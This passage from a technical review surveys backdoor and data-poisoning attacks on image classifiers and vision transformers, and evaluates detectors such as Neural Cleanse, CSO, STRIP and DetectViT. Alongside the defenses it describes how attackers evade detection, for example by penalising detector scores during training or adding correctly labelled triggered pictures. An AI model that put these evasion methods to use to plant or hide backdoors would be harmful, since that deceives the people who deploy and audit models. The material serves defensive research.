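| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 46–55% |

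The older detectors stopped Narcissus but did little against the patch version of Wicked Oddities. FLARE stopped every attack but made the classifier almost useless. SAGE gave the best balance, but a backdoor that still works 46 per cent of the time is a serious problem. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 Bullseye Polytope poisons.

SAGE's main weakness is that it needs known poisons. If 1 per cent of the pictures are poisoned, an expert who never makes mistakes has to inspect about 200 random pictures to find two. With the annotators' miss rate of 86 per cent, it would take about 1,400. At the same miss rate, with 50 poisons in 50,000 pictures, it would take about 14,000. The paper assumes slower and more careful inspection, and investigators may also have confirmed poisons after an attack has come to light. In a routine check of a new dataset, though, the defender has to find some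 poisons before using SAGE to find others.

SAGE is therefore evidence against the claim that gradient-matched poisons are nearly impossible to filter, but only when the defender already has examples of them. An attacker could respond by making the poisons less similar to one another, though this would make them somewhat less effective. The paper discusses this response but does not test it, nor does it test SAGE against Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch.

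### Trapping the backdoor instead of sorting the pictures

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind Convex Polytope) describes a defense that doesn't require deciding which images are poisoned. It adds a small side branch parallel to the main network during training. A trigger is easier to learn than the appearance of a truck, so the side branch tends to learn the backdoor first. The training loss then pushes the main network and the side branch towards different features and predictions. After training, the defender discards the side branch.

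The network's prediction during training is a weighted average of the two branches,

$$P(x)=w_{\text{main}}\,P_{\text{main}}(x)+w_{\text{side}}\,P_{\text{side}}(x),$$

with more weight on the branch that is less certain. This lets the main branch learn easy clean pictures that the side branch has already picked up. With fixed equal weights, the defence still stopped BadNets, but accuracy fell to 82 per cent.

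Zhu and colleagues tested the defence against ten backdoor attacks, usually with 10 per cent of the data poisoned, and report attack success rates near or below 1 per cent without using any trusted pictures. When any one of the defence's four extra loss terms was removed, the warping attack WaNet succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

Their results also show that sorting the training data can reduce accuracy when none of it is poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10, an ordinary network reached 91.2 per cent accuracy and theirs reached 90.4. Five defences that divide the training data into clean and suspect parts reached only 70 to 86 per cent, because they treated some clean pictures as poisoned.

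The side branch can only trap a rule that is easier to learn than the ordinary classes. The ten attacks do not include gradient matching for a single target, which provides no shared trigger. They also do not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, so the results do not show whether the main network would learn a trigger deliberately made harder to learn.

### When most flagged pictures are clean

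The first section's example had 500 poisons among the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 and a detector with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If the attacker has altered only 50 pictures, the same detector flags on average

$$0.95\times50+0.05\times49{,}950=47.5+2{,}497.5=2{,}545$$

pictures, of which under 2 per cent are poisons. For half of the flagged pictures to be poisons, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent.

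The same arithmetic applies to SAGE. In the gradient-matching test above, it wrongly removed about 0.8 per cent of the clean pictures, and just over half of the pictures it removed were poisoned. If its rates stayed the same with 50 poisons instead of 500, it would remove about 48 poisons and 420 clean pictures, so only about one in ten of the removed pictures would be poisoned.

Discarding all 2,545 pictures is reasonable if the defender has plenty of similar ones and only wants a safe classifier. It removes about 5 per cent of the dataset, and networks trained on 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 still reached 93.9 per cent accuracy in the availability experiments. Two or three poisons would remain on average, which is probably too few for most of the CIFAR-10 attacks described so far.

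Deleting flagged pictures is a worse choice for a small dataset or one with rare classes, because a detector that looks for outliers is likely to flag unusual clean pictures. A medical dataset with 40 scans of a rare tumour could lose many of them with hardly any change in the classifier's overall accuracy. The defender should check how many pictures each class and subgroup would lose before deleting anything.

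## Finding a trigger after training, in the model or in its inputs

A company that downloads a trained classifier usually gets the weights but not the training pictures, so it cannot check them for poisons. It can still examine the network before using it, or test each picture that arrives afterwards. Both approaches can search for a backdoor because it has to use the same rule to push many different pictures into the attacker's class.

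### Searching for the smallest change that works

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, tries to rebuild the trigger. For each class $t$ in turn, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ that together move every clean picture into that class:

$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p,\qquad \min_{m,p}\ \sum_x \ell\big(F(x',\theta),t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1 .$$

The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of replaced pixels. The network's weights stay fixed. Making a clean network classify trucks, cats and frogs as birds requires covering much of each picture, but if the network has a backdoor for "bird", a few pixels are enough, and the mask shrinks to about the size of the trigger.

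The defender then has one mask size per class and has to decide whether the smallest is suspicious. An average would be a poor yardstick, because a single extreme value shifts it. Neural Cleanse uses the median $M$ of the mask sizes and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from $M$. A class with mask size $s_t$ gets the outlier score

$$a_t=0.6745\,\frac{M-s_t}{\text{MAD}} .$$

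The constant makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations, and Neural Cleanse flags a class that scores above 2.

Suppose nine classes have masks of 38, 40, 41, 42, 43, 44, 45, 47 and 50 pixels, and "bird" has one of 9. The median is 42.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so "bird" scores 9.0. But when the other masks are close in size, even a modest difference can exceed the cutoff. If the network were clean and the mask for "bird" had 34 pixels, its score would be 2.3, and Neural Cleanse would raise a false alarm.

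In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested Neural Cleanse under harder conditions than most papers use. They poisoned only as much data as each attack needed to succeed around 90 per cent of the time, and counted a detection only if the detector also identified the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected BadNets in 90 per cent of runs but WaNet in only 26 per cent. WaNet warps the whole picture, so no small patch can imitate it. Neural Cleanse also flagged clean networks in 28 per cent of runs, and in 90 per cent on a 40-class subset of TinyImageNet.

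### Excluding a class's ordinary features

MM-BD, a later detector, makes no assumption about the trigger's form. It searches for an input that gives one class the largest possible lead over the next, and treats an unusually large lead as a sign of a backdoor. It needs no clean pictures, but it can wrongly flag a clean class with very distinctive features, because such a class can also have a large lead.

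A small example shows the problem and the remedy Yang and colleagues propose. Suppose a network has three features, and its final layer gives "frog" the weights (3, 0, 0) and "bird" the weights (0, 2, 1). Clean frogs lie along the first axis, clean birds lie along the second, and the trigger adds to the third. Among all feature vectors of length 1, the highest score is 3 for "frog" and $\sqrt5\approx2.2$ for "bird", so "frog" looks more suspicious even though the trigger raises the score for "bird". The remedy is to exclude the direction of each class's own clean pictures from the search for that class. The highest score then falls to 0 for "frog" and 1 for "bird", and the remaining 1 comes entirely from the feature the trigger adds to.

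Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) applies this idea to real networks, where the directions are not so tidy. Using about ten clean pictures per class, the defender learns a set of weights $v_t$ between 0 and 1 that picks out the features the network needs to recognise class $t$. The search for a suspicious input $z$ then pays a penalty for resembling the class's $n$ clean pictures $x_i$ in those features:

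$$C_t(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(\phi(z),\,v_t\odot\phi(x_i)\big)\Big).$$

A defender can add the penalty to Neural Cleanse, MM-BD and other detectors that work by optimisation. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on CIFAR-10. The Input-aware attack computes a different trigger for each picture, and the Bpp attack reduces the number of colour shades.

| Network | Data poisoned | Neural Cleanse | With CSO | MM-BD | With CSO |
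|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| BadNets | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| WaNet | 5% | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Input-aware | 5% | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 0 | 4 | 30 | 76 |
| Bpp | 1% | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |

Each figure comes from ten networks with five runs on each, so differences of a few points mean little. The large gains are more convincing because they recur across attacks and datasets. The low figures are partly due to how little data was poisoned. With 10 per cent poisoned, MM-BD with CSO found every label-consistent backdoor and 88 per cent of the Bpp ones.

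Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method. They used a dog's face as the trigger for a backdoor whose target class was "dog", so that the trigger's features would overlap with those that CSO excludes. The detector still found at least 90 per cent of these backdoors, and 98 per cent of those made with Adaptive-Blend, which reduces the separation between clean and poisoned pictures. It did worse against an older attack in which the attacker controls training and penalises any difference between the features of clean and triggered pictures. MM-BD alone never found that backdoor, and adding CSO raised the detection rate to 40 per cent.

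A much simpler method, which requires no surrogate network or knowledge of the detector, was about as effective. In a backdoor meant to work on only one source class, the attacker can also put the trigger on pictures from other classes and leave their labels correct. Yang and colleagues started with a BadNets attack that mislabelled 50 of the CIFAR-10 pictures (0.1 per cent). Adding 150 triggered pictures with correct labels cut detection from 96 to 46 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell only from 92 to 89 per cent.

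### Sending random numbers through the last layer

Rebuilding a trigger for every class is slow. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026; not the Yu and colleagues who studied availability attacks) cites a running time of over eight days for Neural Cleanse on a network with 250 classes. The paper's detector, HTell, feeds random feature lists directly into the final classification layers and checks whether one class gets an unusual share of the responses. It needs no images and doesn't run the rest of the network.

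The idea is that a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that belongs to the attacker's class. Consider a final layer that gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot h+b_i$ for a feature list $h$. If every entry of $h$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the average score is

$$\tfrac12\sum_j w_{ij}+b_i .$$

Training on triggered pictures can raise some of the target class's weights or its constant $b_i$, and either change raises this average. HTell uses such uniformly distributed numbers for networks whose features cannot be negative, and normally distributed numbers for other networks.

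Yu and colleagues tested HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean networks, covering 21 attacks and 14 architectures. It detected 99.03 per cent of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of the clean ones, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per network. That makes it practical to scan a whole library of shared models. But if backdoors are rare in the library, most alarms will be false, so HTell would work best as a first filter before a slower examination.

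An attacker who controls training could evade the average-score test above by penalising any class whose weights respond too strongly to random features. A clean network might also favour one class, for example because it was trained on more pictures of that class.

Yu and colleagues built both the detector and the collection of networks. TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, separated these roles. Teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on networks the teams had not seen. The teams also received labelled example networks, so a good score shows that a detector works on new networks made in a similar way. This is a stricter test than a designer's own benchmark, but someone who downloads an arbitrary network needs a detector that also works on networks made in other ways.

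### Clean-label backdoors and the missing outlier

All these detectors look for a class that stands out from the others. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, looked for the outlier elsewhere and found that a clean-label attack may not produce one.

One method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a network by training a small number of parameters. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and learns a correction $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. The defender fits a separate correction for each class and measures its relative size, $\|\Delta W\|/\|W\|$, and its alignment with $W$. A class is most suspicious when its correction is small and closely aligned with $W$, because a network that has already learned a shortcut to that class should need only such a correction to fit it.

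When 20 per cent of the training data was poisoned and mislabelled, the method ranked the right class first in 86.7 per cent of cases, compared with 80.0 per cent for MM-BD and 35.1 per cent for Neural Cleanse. It did much worse when less of the data was poisoned. With 1 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it returned about three classes on average, and the right one was among them 42 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for three of the ten classes picked at random. The method also wrongly flagged 12 of 48 clean networks.

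Arazzi and Nocera then tested four CIFAR-10 networks backdoored with Narcissus, an attack that keeps the labels correct and computes its trigger from the target class. Neural Cleanse missed the target class in both networks they tried it on. K-Arm, a faster trigger search, missed it in all four. MM-BD and their own method each found it in one of the four.

They built three further detectors that make no assumption about the type of attack, but none solved the problem. The first rebuilt a trigger for every class and compared the mask sizes. Every class had a trigger of about 30 to 50 pixels that worked around 96 per cent of the time, and the true target's trigger was the sixth smallest in one network and the ninth smallest in another. The paper's main text describes these rebuilt triggers as large and diffuse, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers, but the target does not stand out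 under either description. A computed perturbation can push pictures into any class even in a clean network, so an optimiser may find such a shortcut whether or not the attacker planted one.

The second detector flagged classes with unusually low or high alignment, because the Narcissus target tended to fall on the low side. But one clean network produced a stronger outlier (2.08 on the standardised scale) than the real targets (0.8 to 1.4). The rule also cut the detection rate for BadNets from 86 to 29 per cent. The third detector checked whether the signal stayed the same when the defender fitted the corrections to synthetic pictures made in three ways. In one network the target's scores were −1.02, 0.74 and −0.57, which average only −0.28.

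Arazzi and Nocera conclude that the traces of a clean-label backdoor are weaker than the ordinary variation between classes. This conclusion is somewhat broader than their evidence, which comes from four networks and one attack. They did not test CSO, which Yang and colleagues found raised MM-BD's detection rate for Narcissus from 16 to 56 per cent on ten CIFAR-10 networks. Picking one of the ten classes at random would be right 10 per cent of the time, so some trace seems to remain, but a detector that misses almost half of these backdoors cannot establish that a network is free of them.

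Failing to name the class matters because the repair depends on knowing it. When Arazzi and Nocera specified the class to treat, their repair method cut the success rate of Narcissus from about 100 per cent to between 0 and 8.7 per cent and lowered accuracy by 2 to 14 points. When they applied it to all ten classes in one of the networks instead, accuracy fell by 13 points and the backdoor still worked every time.

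### A hidden class instead of a trigger

An attacker can also teach a classifier a harmful rule without any trigger. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2026) describes an attacker who adds training pictures of something outside the classifier's list of classes and labels them as one of the listed classes. For example, a system that recognises friendly vehicles might learn to accept an enemy vehicle as one of them. Ordinary testing cannot reveal this, because the test set contains only the listed classes. Neural Cleanse is unsuited to this attack because it searches for a pattern that the attacker adds to other pictures, and here there is none.

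Their detector, LC-CSO, searches for an input that looks like none of the known classes but still gets a confident label. Let $\mu_k$ be the average of the characteristic features of class $k$, computed from about 30 clean pictures, and $H(z)$ the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is low when the network is confident. The search minimises

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(\phi(z),\mu_k\big)\Big)+\beta H(z)$$

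from many random starting points, where $K$ is the number of known classes. Among the results to which the network gives a confident label, the detector takes the one that least resembles the known classes. If the resemblance is below a threshold, it flags the network and names the predicted class as the target. In a clean network, an input with no familiar features should not get a confident label.

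That assumption is debatable, since adversarial examples show that networks can be confident about very strange inputs. The threshold therefore matters a great deal, and a buyer with one network may have to estimate it from clean networks trained on similar data. Yang and colleagues trained ten clean networks and 90 attacked ones on each of two datasets. For each attacked network, they gave every training picture of the hidden class the target's label. On CIFAR-10, half of the pictures with that label then show something else, which is far more poisoned data than most backdoors use. An attacker who added only a few mislabeled pictures would probably leave a weaker trace, and perhaps a less reliable rule.

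The detector can also limit the fine detail in the optimised input, which produces a smoother picture that may give an investigator some idea of what the hidden class looks like.

### Predictions that are too stable

An operator who cannot rule out a backdoor can still test each incoming picture. Several backdoor checks flag a prediction that stays the same when it should change, because a strong trigger can determine the label even when the rest of the picture is badly damaged. Feature squeezing, by contrast, flags predictions that change too easily.

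STRIP, from 2019, overlays the incoming picture with $N$ other pictures, one at a time, and measures the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_n)\log_2 p_k(x_n).$$

Here $x_n$ is the $n$-th blend and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. A picture of a truck blended with one of a cat should give an uncertain prediction, and an even split between two classes gives an entropy of 1. If the truck picture contains a trigger for "bird", the network may classify every blend as a bird with near certainty, and the entropy is then close to 0. STRIP flags pictures with a low average entropy across their blends.

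SCALE-UP, from 2023, needs only the predicted labels. It multiplies all pixel values by several factors, caps them at the maximum and counts how often the label stays the same. Suppose a picture of a truck carries a small black-and-white patch that makes the network label it "bird". The operator makes five copies, with pixel values multiplied by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The truck's greys brighten towards white, but the patch does not change, because black stays at 0 and white stays at 255. All five copies are labelled "bird", so the score is $5/5=1$. A clean picture of a truck keeps its label in the first two copies, but the other three are so washed out that they get other labels, so its score is $2/5=0.4$. A threshold of 0.5 flags only the picture with the patch. However, a clean, dark photograph with a bold outline might keep its label in three or more copies and trigger a false alarm.

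TeCo, also from 2023, applies several kinds of corruption to a picture, such as blur, noise and compression, at increasing strength. It records the strength at which each one first changes the label and calculates the standard deviation of these strengths. For a clean picture, four corruptions might change the label at strengths 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.5. In a picture with a trigger, blur and noise might destroy the trigger and change the label at strength 1, while changes in brightness and contrast might not do so until strength 5. The standard deviation is then 2, and TeCo flags the picture.

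All three checks assume that the trigger works regardless of the picture around it. A backdoor that responds only to triggered cats can escape STRIP, because blending the cat with a truck weakens the cat features that the backdoor also needs. Triggers computed for one particular picture can escape for a similar reason, since blending changes that picture. Blending may also make a faint trigger too weak to work. In each case the predicted label changes after blending, as it would for a normal picture, so the check misses the trigger. An attacker who controls the labels could also train the network on brightened or blended triggered pictures with their correct labels, so that the backdoor switches off whenever a check alters the picture.

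### Comparing attention heads

In a vision transformer, each layer has several attention heads, which separately compute how much weight to give each patch of the picture. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses differences between the heads to detect triggers. (This is a different group from those behind MetaPoison and *Unlearnable Examples*.) On a clean picture, the heads usually concentrate on different areas. An obvious trigger patch draws most of them to the same place, while a faint pattern across the whole picture affects some heads much more than others.

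The detector reads the attention that the network's summary token pays to each patch. For head $h$ in layer $l$, this gives a list $a^{l,h}$ of shares that add up to one. Two scores capture the two effects:

$$S_{\text{same}}=\max_l\ \operatorname*{mean}_{h<h'}\cos\big(a^{l,h},a^{l,h'}\big),\qquad S_{\text{uneven}}=\max_l\ \operatorname*{Var}_h\,H\big(a^{l,h}\big).$$

The first measure is high when the heads attend to the same patches. The second is high when some heads focus narrowly and others spread their attention. The operator computes both for 64 to 128 unrelated clean pictures and flags any later picture that scores more than three standard deviations above the average on either measure.

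Huang and colleagues compared how well DetectViT and older checks detect attacks against transformers. In each table cell, the first number is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate, both in per cent.

| Check | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 78.0 / 61.9 | 55.0 / 51.8 | 99.2 / 39.5 | 1.8–4.3 |
| SCALE-UP | 88.7 / 30.7 | 85.0 / 42.0 | 91.8 / 65.0 | 0.02–0.07 |
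| DetectViT | 100 / 1.6 | 90.8 / 5.9 | 100 / 0.2 | 0.01–0.02 |

TeCo did hardly better than guessing against TrojViT, and SCALE-UP flagged almost two thirds of the clean pictures in the BadCLIP test, which is too many false alarms for any operator to use it. But these attacks all use patches optimised against a transformer, so the older checks may do better against a plain BadNets patch on a convolutional network. DetectViT is fast because it uses attention values that the network already computes.

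DetectViT also works when the network produces text instead of a class label. BadVision, an attack on a model that describes pictures in words, blends a faint pattern into the whole picture. DetectViT found 96 per cent of these pictures, with 3 per cent false positives. Only its second score detected any of them.

The false positive rate depends on the pictures used to set the thresholds. When these were 128 photographs of food instead of plants and animals, the rate rose from 0.2 to 8.5 per cent for BadCLIP and from 5.9 to 11.8 per cent for TrojViT. The method also works only on networks with a summary token, and it cannot detect a backdoor whose trigger is a natural feature of the scene.

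Huang and colleagues then assumed the attacker knew about the detector. The attacker added one or both scores to the training loss so that triggered pictures would produce normal attention.

| Attack | Scores penalised | Detected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | both | 100% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | neither | 100% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | both | 0.3% | 14.9% |
| BadVision | neither | 96% | 99% |
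| BadVision | the second | 0% | 35% |
| BadVision | both | 0% | 11% |

For BadViT, the penalty failed to hide the trigger and cut accuracy on clean pictures from 83 to 41 per cent. The other two attacks escaped detection almost completely but worked much less often. Huang and colleagues take this as proof that an attacker cannot remove the signs without destroying the attack, but a backdoor that works 35 per cent of the time without detection has not been destroyed, and the model's performance on clean pictures barely changed. If attempts were independent, an attacker who could try three pictures would have about a 73 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

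The test on TrojViT provides little evidence about informed attackers, because TrojViT's backdoor sits in the final layer and the penalty changed nothing in the part of the network that DetectViT examines. DetectViT's experiments do not include PASTA, the transformer backdoor described earlier, which would be a harder test because it already trains the network to keep its attention close to normal on triggered pictures.

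### Removing one region at a time

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes TRIM, a check for operators who can only send pictures to a classifier and read its answers. TRIM divides a picture into regions with a ready-made segmentation model, ignores those larger than a quarter of the picture, and replaces each remaining region in turn with plausible background. If replacing a region changes the label, TRIM treats that region as a possible trigger. It then replaces all the suspicious regions together and classifies the repaired picture.

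Defences tuned to small patches can fail on larger ones. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 with patches of 3 × 3 and 7 × 7 pixels. After TRIM, the average attack success rate was 3.1 per cent with the smaller patches and 1.1 per cent with the larger ones, perhaps because a larger patch is easier to separate from its surroundings. After ZIP, an older defence that transforms the picture to try to restore the right prediction, the rate was 39 per cent with the smaller patches and 64 per cent with the larger ones.

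TRIM wrongly flagged 2.9 to 6.2 per cent of clean pictures in four harder tests, which included two simultaneous triggers and one trigger split into several parts. It was weakest against input-aware triggers, which still succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time. Two triggers for the same class can also evade detection, since removing either one leaves the label unchanged. The tests did not include WaNet, whose warp leaves no separate region to remove.

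With 7 × 7 BadNets patches, accuracy on clean pictures was 82.3 per cent without a defence and 87.2 per cent with TRIM. Filling in parts of clean pictures is unlikely to make them easier to classify, so the two figures may come from different training runs or settings.

The time needed depends on how carefully the operator fills in the regions. A diffusion model takes 5.9 seconds for one reconstruction, while a simple algorithm that copies nearby colours takes 0.02 seconds. TRIM also keeps a record of the regions it has already checked. After 1,000 pictures, it had to fill in only 10 per cent of the regions on CIFAR-10 and 28 per cent on a ten-class part of ImageNet.

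### Why targeted poisoning leaves nothing to find

Targeted poisoning that makes a network classify one unaltered picture of a bird as a dog does not create a pattern that makes the network classify other birds, or trucks, as dogs. Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on all clean pictures, so the smallest mask it finds for "dog" may be no smaller than it would have been without the poisons.

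Excluding ordinary features does not help much either. CSO searches for inputs that the network strongly classifies as dogs through features that dogs lack, and LC-CSO searches for inputs that are unlike every known class but still get a confident prediction. The chosen bird still looks like a bird, and the network may have moved its decision boundary only slightly to classify this one picture as a dog. A search that starts from random inputs is unlikely to reach that point in feature space.

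Checks on incoming pictures have the same problem because the target is an ordinary photograph. TRIM has no foreign region to remove, and DetectViT has no trigger that would draw the attention heads together. STRIP and SCALE-UP flag pictures whose label survives heavy damage. If the target is close to the boundary, its wrong label is more likely to be fragile, so these checks are even less likely to flag it. A check for fragile predictions might flag the target, but it would also flag many clean pictures near a boundary.

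Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the error either, as in the luggage example. A defender who knew which picture to examine could see that its label was wrong. Otherwise, the best remaining evidence is the altered training pictures, which someone who received only the finished network does not have.

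## What attacks and detectors achieve when re-tested under common conditions

Most of the success and detection rates so far come from the people who designed the method, each using their own choice of dataset, network and training settings. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested six attacks under the same conditions, and most did far worse than in the papers that introduced them. The re-test is not fully independent, because one of the researchers, Tom Goldstein, had also worked on feature collision, Convex Polytope and gradient matching. His involvement is a reason for some caution about gradient matching's good score, but hardly about the poor scores of the other two.

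### Settings that raised the original success rates

Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated one of the original experiments for each of four attacks. Feature collision succeeded in 92 per cent of attempts, Convex Polytope in 88 per cent, label-consistent backdoors in 86 per cent and hidden-trigger backdoors in 69 per cent. The researchers then changed one part of the setup at a time. The table shows some of the largest drops in success rate.

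| Attack | Change to the original experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | common optimiser, random crops and flips | 92% | 51% |
| Convex Polytope | common optimiser, random crops and flips | 88% | 19% |
| Hidden trigger | ResNet-18 instead of a small, older network | 69% | 18% |
| Feature collision | mirror image of the target | 92% | 7% |

The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used victim networks trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Most people train convolutional networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), and networks trained that way proved much harder to poison. The mirror-image result matters for attacks on cameras, because an attacker who cannot predict even a left-right flip is unlikely to predict the exact photograph.

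Some of the "clean-label" poisons were also easy to see. Feature collision had no limit on the change to any one pixel, and in one example it made a cat unrecognisable. Convex Polytope allowed changes of up to 25.5 out of 255. All four attacks became weaker when the limit was 8.

In the original transfer-learning experiments, the victim adapted the network to images already used to pretrain it. An attacker in this setting can alter the training data only during the last few epochs. When Schwarzschild and colleagues pretrained the network on CIFAR-100 and adapted it to CIFAR-10, every attack except Convex Polytope did worse.

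The poisoned share of the training set, the usual measure of the attacker's budget, also proved unreliable. When the researchers kept it at 1 per cent and varied the size of the training set, success rates followed no consistent trend. The curves for feature collision and Convex Polytope crossed, so which attack looked better depended on the size of the dataset.

### The fixed scenarios and their scores

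The benchmark fixes all of these choices. Every attack uses the same targets and base images, which are set by a random seed. No pixel value may change by more than 8, and the victim trains with SGD, crops and flips. Each CIFAR-10 score comes from 100 trials.

In the transfer-learning scenario, the victim freezes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fits a new final layer to 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. The attacker either has a copy of that network or has to compute the poisons on a different one. In the other scenario, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 pictures, with 500 poisoned. The attacker has a ResNet-18, and the victim uses a ResNet-18 or one of two other architectures. On the benchmark's website, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues list these success rates, in per cent:

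| Attack | Transfer, known network | Transfer, unknown network | Scratch, ResNet-18 | Scratch, MobileNetV2 | Scratch, VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Witches' Brew (gradient matching) | – | – | 45 | 25 | 8 |
| Label-consistent | 5 | 6.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden trigger | 10 | 9.5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

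Bullseye Polytope is a serious threat to someone who freezes a public network, because the attacker can download the same one. Its success rate fell from 85 to 8.5 per cent when the attacker did not have the victim's network. The lower figure may somewhat understate the attack, since the poisons were computed on a single network. With several surrogate networks, Bullseye Polytope reached 20 to 25 per cent in its designers' test, where the attacker's and victim's networks shared no training pictures.

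When networks were trained from scratch, only gradient matching clearly worked. The other attacks had such low success rates that ordinary mistakes could explain some of their successes. If a clean network misclassifies 10 per cent of pictures and its mistakes are spread evenly over nine wrong classes, it gives the attacker's label about 1 per cent of the time.

The benchmark's website gives 25 per cent for gradient matching on MobileNetV2, while the *Witches' Brew* paper gives 36 per cent. The higher figure would raise the average over the three networks from 26 to about 30 per cent. If the two figures come from separate sets of 100 trials, chance alone could plausibly explain the 11-point gap. For feature collision on TinyImageNet with an unknown network, the website gives 32 per cent and the benchmark paper gives 2 per cent, which looks like a typing error in one of them.

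The ranking also changes with the dataset. When the victim trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44 per cent) and gradient matching in 8 (32 per cent), which is too small a difference to show which is better. Bullseye Polytope's successes do show that it can work without frozen features, perhaps because the 250 poisons made up half of their class, compared with a tenth in the CIFAR-10 tests.

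The near-zero scores for backdoors apply only to those with correct labels and faint changes. The bound of 8 also covers the trigger patch in the training pictures, and the benchmark does not include BadNets or other attacks that change labels. Attacks that change labels depend much less on the setup. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* tested one that used a white square as its trigger on three simple classifiers that are not neural networks. It worked at least 96.7 per cent of the time with 5 to 20 per cent of the data poisoned. Resistance to accidental labelling errors does not protect a classifier against deliberate ones. One of the three classifiers, a random forest, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when 20 per cent of the labels were random errors, but the backdoor worked on it at least 99 per cent of the time.

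### Some pictures are much easier to poison than others

An average success rate over random targets can hide large differences between them. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu and colleagues, version of September 2026) tests gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of airplanes, trying to have each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. For each of these 900 attacks, eight networks were trained. The paper reports an average success rate of 78.94 per cent, but 58.67 per cent of the attacks succeeded in all eight networks, while 17.44 per cent succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time.

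This spread is too wide to be due to chance. If every attack had the same 79 per cent chance of succeeding in each network, only about 15 per cent of attacks would have succeeded all eight times, and about 1 per cent would have succeeded less than 40 per cent of the time.

The average of 78.94 per cent does not contradict the benchmark's 45 per cent, because the test conditions differed. Xu and colleagues trained their networks for 40 epochs instead of 200, used targets from one class, and do not state a numerical bound on the perturbations.

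They propose a way to predict which targets are easy without running an attack. The defender trains $M$ networks on clean data from different random weights and records, after each of $N$ epochs, whether the network classifies the target $x^t$ correctly. The ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{EPA}(x^t)=\frac{\sum_{m,n}c_{m,n}(x^t)}{M\times N}.$$

Here $c_{m,n}(x^t)$ is 1 if network $m$ gives the picture its true label after epoch $n$, and 0 otherwise. With two networks and five epochs, if one network is right after every epoch and the other only after the last three, the EPA is 8/10. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 networks and 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per picture.

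If networks recognise a picture early in training and keep recognising it whatever their starting weights, the rest of the training data strongly supports its label, and the poisons have to overcome that support. If the predicted label keeps changing during training, the picture is probably close to a decision boundary, and a small shift in that boundary is enough to misclassify it. The finished network's confidence is a poor guide to which pictures are vulnerable. In one test, airplanes with a very high EPA and airplanes with a somewhat lower EPA were all classified correctly with over 99.8 per cent confidence, but the attack succeeded 47 per cent of the time on the very high EPA group and 91 per cent of the time on the other.

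The researchers then compared the 50 pictures with the highest EPA in each class with the 50 lowest. For airplanes, gradient matching succeeded 47.28 per cent of the time on the high group and 93.83 per cent on the low group. A clean network gets some low-EPA pictures wrong anyway, which could exaggerate the gap. But the transfer-learning tests used only pictures that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training, and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 50 per cent of the time on the high group and 95 per cent on the low group.

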